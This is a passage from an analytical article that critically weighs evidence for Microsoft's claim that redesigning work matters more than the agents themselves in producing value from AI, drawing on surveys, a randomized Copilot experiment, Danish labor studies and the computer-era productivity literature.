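Microsoft does not explain how it got from these scores to 67 and 32 percent, but adding up the strengths of the factors in each category could produce those percentages. The organizational factors in the table sum to 219 and the individual ones to 74, and including the weaker factors could easily bring the ratio to about two to one. If Microsoft used this method, the organizational lead depends mostly on culture. Without culture, the other organizational factors would outweigh the individual ones by only about 10 to 30 percent.

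The survey's culture factor has little to do with redesign. Microsoft built it from ten questions on topics such as whether the organization is open and curious about AI, whether people feel safe suggesting new ways of working with it, and whether they are confident using it. Manager support includes encouraging experiments, and talent practices include training. A company could score well on all three factors and still send every proposal through the same eight days of approvals. Team practices and performance evaluation are closer to what Microsoft Japan recommends, but they are among the weaker factors in the table.

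The percentages also don't measure how much a company could increase AI's impact by changing a factor. Shuffling measures how much a factor helps predict a person's score. Suppose two companies use identical agents for identical work. The first has had a good year, and its staff rate both its culture and AI's impact at 4 out of 5. The second has just cut jobs, and its staff rate both at 3. The culture ratings would predict the impact ratings perfectly, even though AI had done the same for both companies and neither had changed a process.

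Something like this probably affects the real survey. The model accounted for about 69 percent of the differences between respondents' impact scores, which is very high for a survey of attitudes. One likely reason is that the questions overlap. A person who feels confident with AI at work will tend to give favorable answers about the company's confidence, the boss's encouragement and AI's benefits.

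Microsoft explains in its notes that each respondent reported everything at a single point in time and that the results are associations, not causal effects. But in the chart's heading it describes the 67 percent as a share of "AI's real impact", and most readers will remember the heading. The split also pools all ten countries, so it is not specific to Japan.

The survey excluded people who never use generative AI, so it would have missed any employees who gave up on AI altogether because their company's rules were too awkward. Such employees are among the most relevant cases, and including them might have strengthened Microsoft's conclusion.

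### Are workers ahead of their organizations?

Microsoft concludes from the same survey that workers are ready for AI and their organizations aren't. It scored each respondent's readiness and their organization's, then sorted people by whether they were clearly above or below the median on each. Roughly half of any group is above its own median, so this method can't show that organizations in general are behind.

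Microsoft found twice as many capable workers in unready organizations (10 percent) as less capable workers in ready ones (5 percent). But half of all respondents were in a middle zone, and both percentages could change if Microsoft drew the borders of that zone differently.

The survey's closest test of redesign is its comparison of Frontier Professionals with all respondents. Frontier Professionals are the 16 percent who reported using agents for complex work, routinely redesigning workflows and taking part in shared AI practices. Among them, 80 percent said they produced work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. That implies about 54 percent for everyone else ((58 − 0.16 × 80) ÷ 0.84).

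That is a large difference, but redesign is only one of three ways these people differ from the rest. They also use agents for harder work, and 36 percent of them have IT roles. An IT specialist with good agents might well report new kinds of work even if the company hadn't changed its processes.

Other answers suggest that few companies have redesigned much. Only 13 percent of respondents said their employer rewards attempts to reinvent work with AI even when results fall short, and 45 percent felt safer focusing on current goals than redesigning work. Karim Lakhani, a Harvard Business School professor who wrote the foreword, warns that agents can "expose brittle processes, unclear decision rights, and weak governance". This is a reasonable argument for fixing such problems, but it doesn't show how much value fixing them would produce.

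### Microsoft's research on companies

On 27 October 2026, Microsoft published *The AI advantage your company can keep*, which draws on research across more than 200 enterprises. According to Microsoft's summary, it covers how shared company knowledge can keep agents coordinated and help the company gain an advantage from what it learns. For instance, if a manufacturer's complaints agent keeps receiving reports of the same fault, the agents that order parts and write manuals should have that information too.

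Sharing knowledge like this is one part of organizational redesign. The summary gives no results, and a sample of 200 companies is persuasive only with a good comparison. If Microsoft compared companies at a single point in time, some that share knowledge and some that don't, the study has much the same weakness as the worker survey. It would be much more convincing if it followed companies before and after they began sharing, alongside similar companies that had not yet started.

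Microsoft's *Agents are here* reports an earlier survey of 500 decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, across 13 countries. The survey relates how prepared a company is to how fast it deploys agents. A company can deploy agents quickly and gain nothing from them, though speed of deployment is a natural thing for a software seller to measure.

According to Microsoft's *The New Benchmark for AI Progress*, the company's Cloud Supply Chain team streamlined six processes from end to end before deploying more than 70 specialized agents. Microsoft calls this approach "lean before agents", named after the lean methods that grew out of Toyota's production system. Cycle times fell by 75 percent in selected workflows.

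Because streamlining came before the agents, it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. If a workflow went from 20 days to 5, streamlining might have saved 12 of the 15 days and the agents 3, or the reverse. The published result fits both cases, and it covers only "selected workflows," which presumably leave out the ones that improved less.

Microsoft also paired its salespeople with agents suited to their roles. The share of time they spent with customers rose from 25 to 50 percent, and revenue per salesperson in the pilot group rose by 9.4 percent. That gain is valuable, but if both figures describe the same people, revenue grew much less than time with customers, which suggests that the salespeople's time was not the main bottleneck. The bottleneck may have been customers' budgets, which a seller can't change by reorganizing.

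### An experiment with Copilot alone

The best evidence on what happens when companies add AI and change little else comes from a randomized experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the researchers followed both halves for six months through Microsoft's usage records.

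Workers who received Copilot, including those who rarely used it, spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The researchers estimated that people who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of their usual email time. These regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. They spent as long in meetings as before and completed about as many documents.

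Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have used the time they saved in meetings to get more done in them, or they may have been unable to change meetings by themselves. The researchers favor the second because workers changed what they could change alone. An employee can answer email differently without asking anyone, but to shorten a weekly meeting, everyone who attends has to agree.

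This fits the bottleneck argument well. But nobody redesigned the work in the experiment, so it can't show that redesign would have produced more value. It also can't show how valuable the quieter hours were, because it had no clear measure of productivity. And regular users did save a good deal of time without any redesign.

Having more colleagues with Copilot made no clear difference to the results. But each firm could buy only 300 licenses, and even in the better-supplied half of the sample, only 37 percent of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average. The experiment might have missed changes that appear once a whole team has the software.

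Use varied widely between firms, from an average of 6 percent of weeks at one to 75 percent at another. The firm a person worked for explained 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for the person's earlier work habits. Training or management could be the reason, which would support Microsoft's emphasis on the organization, but so could the way each firm picked its participants. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, notes that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study because half of the participants would get no license.

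Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. This is less worrying than it would be for a survey because the study used random assignment, and the researchers published several results that a marketing team would not have chosen. They studied the Copilot of 2023 and 2024, an assistant that acted only on request. An agent might replace some meetings by collecting everyone's updates, whereas the assistant could only summarize them.

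### Danish pay and working hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, studied whether AI chatbots affected pay and hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers, to official records, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The average time saving was 3 percent, or about an hour in a standard 37-hour week, and the effect on pay and hours was close to zero.

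The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), uses records up to December 2024 and rules out average effects larger than 2 percent. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93 percent had used one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day.

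This independently supports the view that organizations affect how much people get from AI. But it concerns encouragement, software and training, which are cheaper and easier than redesigning a process. The employers also weren't chosen at random, so staff at the more active ones might have taken to chatbots anyway.

Two years after ChatGPT appeared, pay and hours had not changed measurably even at workplaces that made all three investments. These employers had changed some of the work. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. A supporter of redesign could still argue that these employers had not gone far enough. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who switched occupations than for other workers, but too few switched to affect average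 pay.

Chatbots could have created value despite the zero. Among users, 85 percent put the time they saved into other tasks, so their companies could have produced more in the same hours. Profits could also have risen without pay rising. The researchers could not check either possibility because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Their results also predate the wide use of agents.

### Surveys of companies in 2026

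Studies of companies' results in 2026 rely mostly on what managers report. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

Genpact, a business services company, asked 2,005 executives in 17 industries specifically about agents, and 79 percent had them in production, according to Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*. On average, 49 percent of the AI projects their companies had funded over two years delivered the value they expected, but that figure covers all AI projects, not only those using agents.

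Executives most often cited difficulty using freed time as an obstacle (46 percent), yet 77 percent said their organization had a defined approach to using it. At least 23 percent of the sample (77 + 46 − 100) must therefore have reported both the approach and the difficulty. This supports the bottleneck argument and suggests that planning a redesign of work is much easier than carrying it out.

Genpact and the consulting firm BCG both sell help with this problem. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey of 11,749 people, some of them in Japan, is subtitled "Strategy Matters More Than Tools". That conclusion helps BCG sell strategy advice, just as Microsoft's helps it sell agents. Because these companies would all profit from the same advice, their agreement adds little to the evidence for it.

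### The precedent of computers

Economists found a similar pattern when companies bought computers. Robert Solow observed in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 2002, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published evidence from individual firms that computers, reorganized workplaces and skilled staff were worth more together than separately. Dillon and colleagues cite that study to support the point that larger gains often require new processes and responsibilities.

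Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve." A company that adopts a major technology first spends heavily on training and new processes. The statistics mostly don't count this spending as investment, so the company's measured productivity dips before it rises. If 5 of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work, output might drop to 95 percent of its former level and later reach 110 percent.

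Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a dip in Denmark. To a manager, a company at the bottom of the J-curve looks just like one whose project is failing. The curve is a good reason to be patient for a while, but a manager could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result.

### Other explanations for poor results

Agents may be too unreliable for the job. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and an agent's version takes 15 minutes to check. If one in five of the agent's reports is unusable and an employee has to start again, each report takes 27 minutes on average. If three in five are unusable, the average is 51 minutes, and the agent saves only nine. Reorganizing the department would then help much less than a more reliable agent.

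A company may also give an agent the wrong task. An agent that writes a monthly report in seconds saves little time if the report used to take an hour, and the report has no value if nobody reads it. A company can quickly pick a better task without changing anybody's role, although Microsoft could reasonably count choosing tasks as part of redesign.

The value also depends on what the agent costs to run. If an employee's time costs ¥3,000 an hour, saving 30 minutes is worth ¥1,500. Cowork's credits cost one cent each, so at about ¥160 to the dollar, a task that uses 500 credits costs ¥800 and the company saves ¥700. If the task uses 1,000 credits, it costs ¥1,600 and the company loses ¥100 each time, however well it has organized the work.

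Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, repeated the forecast on 23 November, citing rising costs and unclear value among the reasons. The forecast still has a year to run, so it is not evidence that the projects have failed. Some cancellations would also be good management, since a company that tries ten agents and keeps the best six cancels 40 percent of them.

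The most serious problem for the redesign claim is that well-run companies may both reorganize more and gain more from agents. Suppose 50 well-run companies gain 10 percent from agents and 50 badly run ones gain 2 percent, whether or not they reorganize. If 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the others reorganize, those that reorganized gain 8.4 percent on average and the rest gain 3.6 percent. Reorganizing appears to more than double the gain, even though it has no effect in this example.

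A company with many similar branches could avoid this problem. With 40 branches, it could randomly assign 10 to get agents, 10 to get a redesigned process, 10 to get both and 10 to get neither. Suppose processing time falls by 10 percent with agents alone and by 30 percent with redesign alone. If it falls by 40 percent with both, the agents add 10 points with or without redesign, so redesign is useful but isn't the key to the agents' value. If it falls by 60 percent with both, the agents add 30 points in redesigned branches rather than 10, and Microsoft Japan is right that redesign is the key to their value.

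### Does the advice mainly suit the seller?

The redesign claim is very hard to refute. If a customer reorganizes and agents still don't produce value, Microsoft can blame the customer for not reorganizing enough. Without a definition of "enough", no such result could count against the claim.

Microsoft also earns more when customers follow the advice. It already charges for Cowork by use, and according to Duprey, Satya Nadella told investors that spending will grow as agents take on higher-value work. A company that rebuilds a process around agents will run them far more than one that lets its staff try them occasionally, and would find it harder to switch suppliers. At Ignite, Nadella announced Agent 365 Business Analytics, which compares a customer's AI spending with time saved and estimated financial value, so Microsoft will also be estimating the return on its own products.

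This is a good reason to discount Microsoft's own figures, but the idea behind the claim doesn't depend on them. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reached a similar conclusion about computers two decades before Microsoft sold agents. The Danish researchers found that workers report the greatest benefits where employers combine tools, training and encouragement. These findings make it quite likely that the organization affects what a company gets from AI. They don't show that redesigning work around agents pays for itself, or that it matters more than the quality and price of the agents.

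A customer can make the claim testable in its own case. Before reorganizing, it can choose a result it cares about, such as how many days a proposal takes or the cost of handling an invoice, and agree with Microsoft on what level, by what date, would count as failure.
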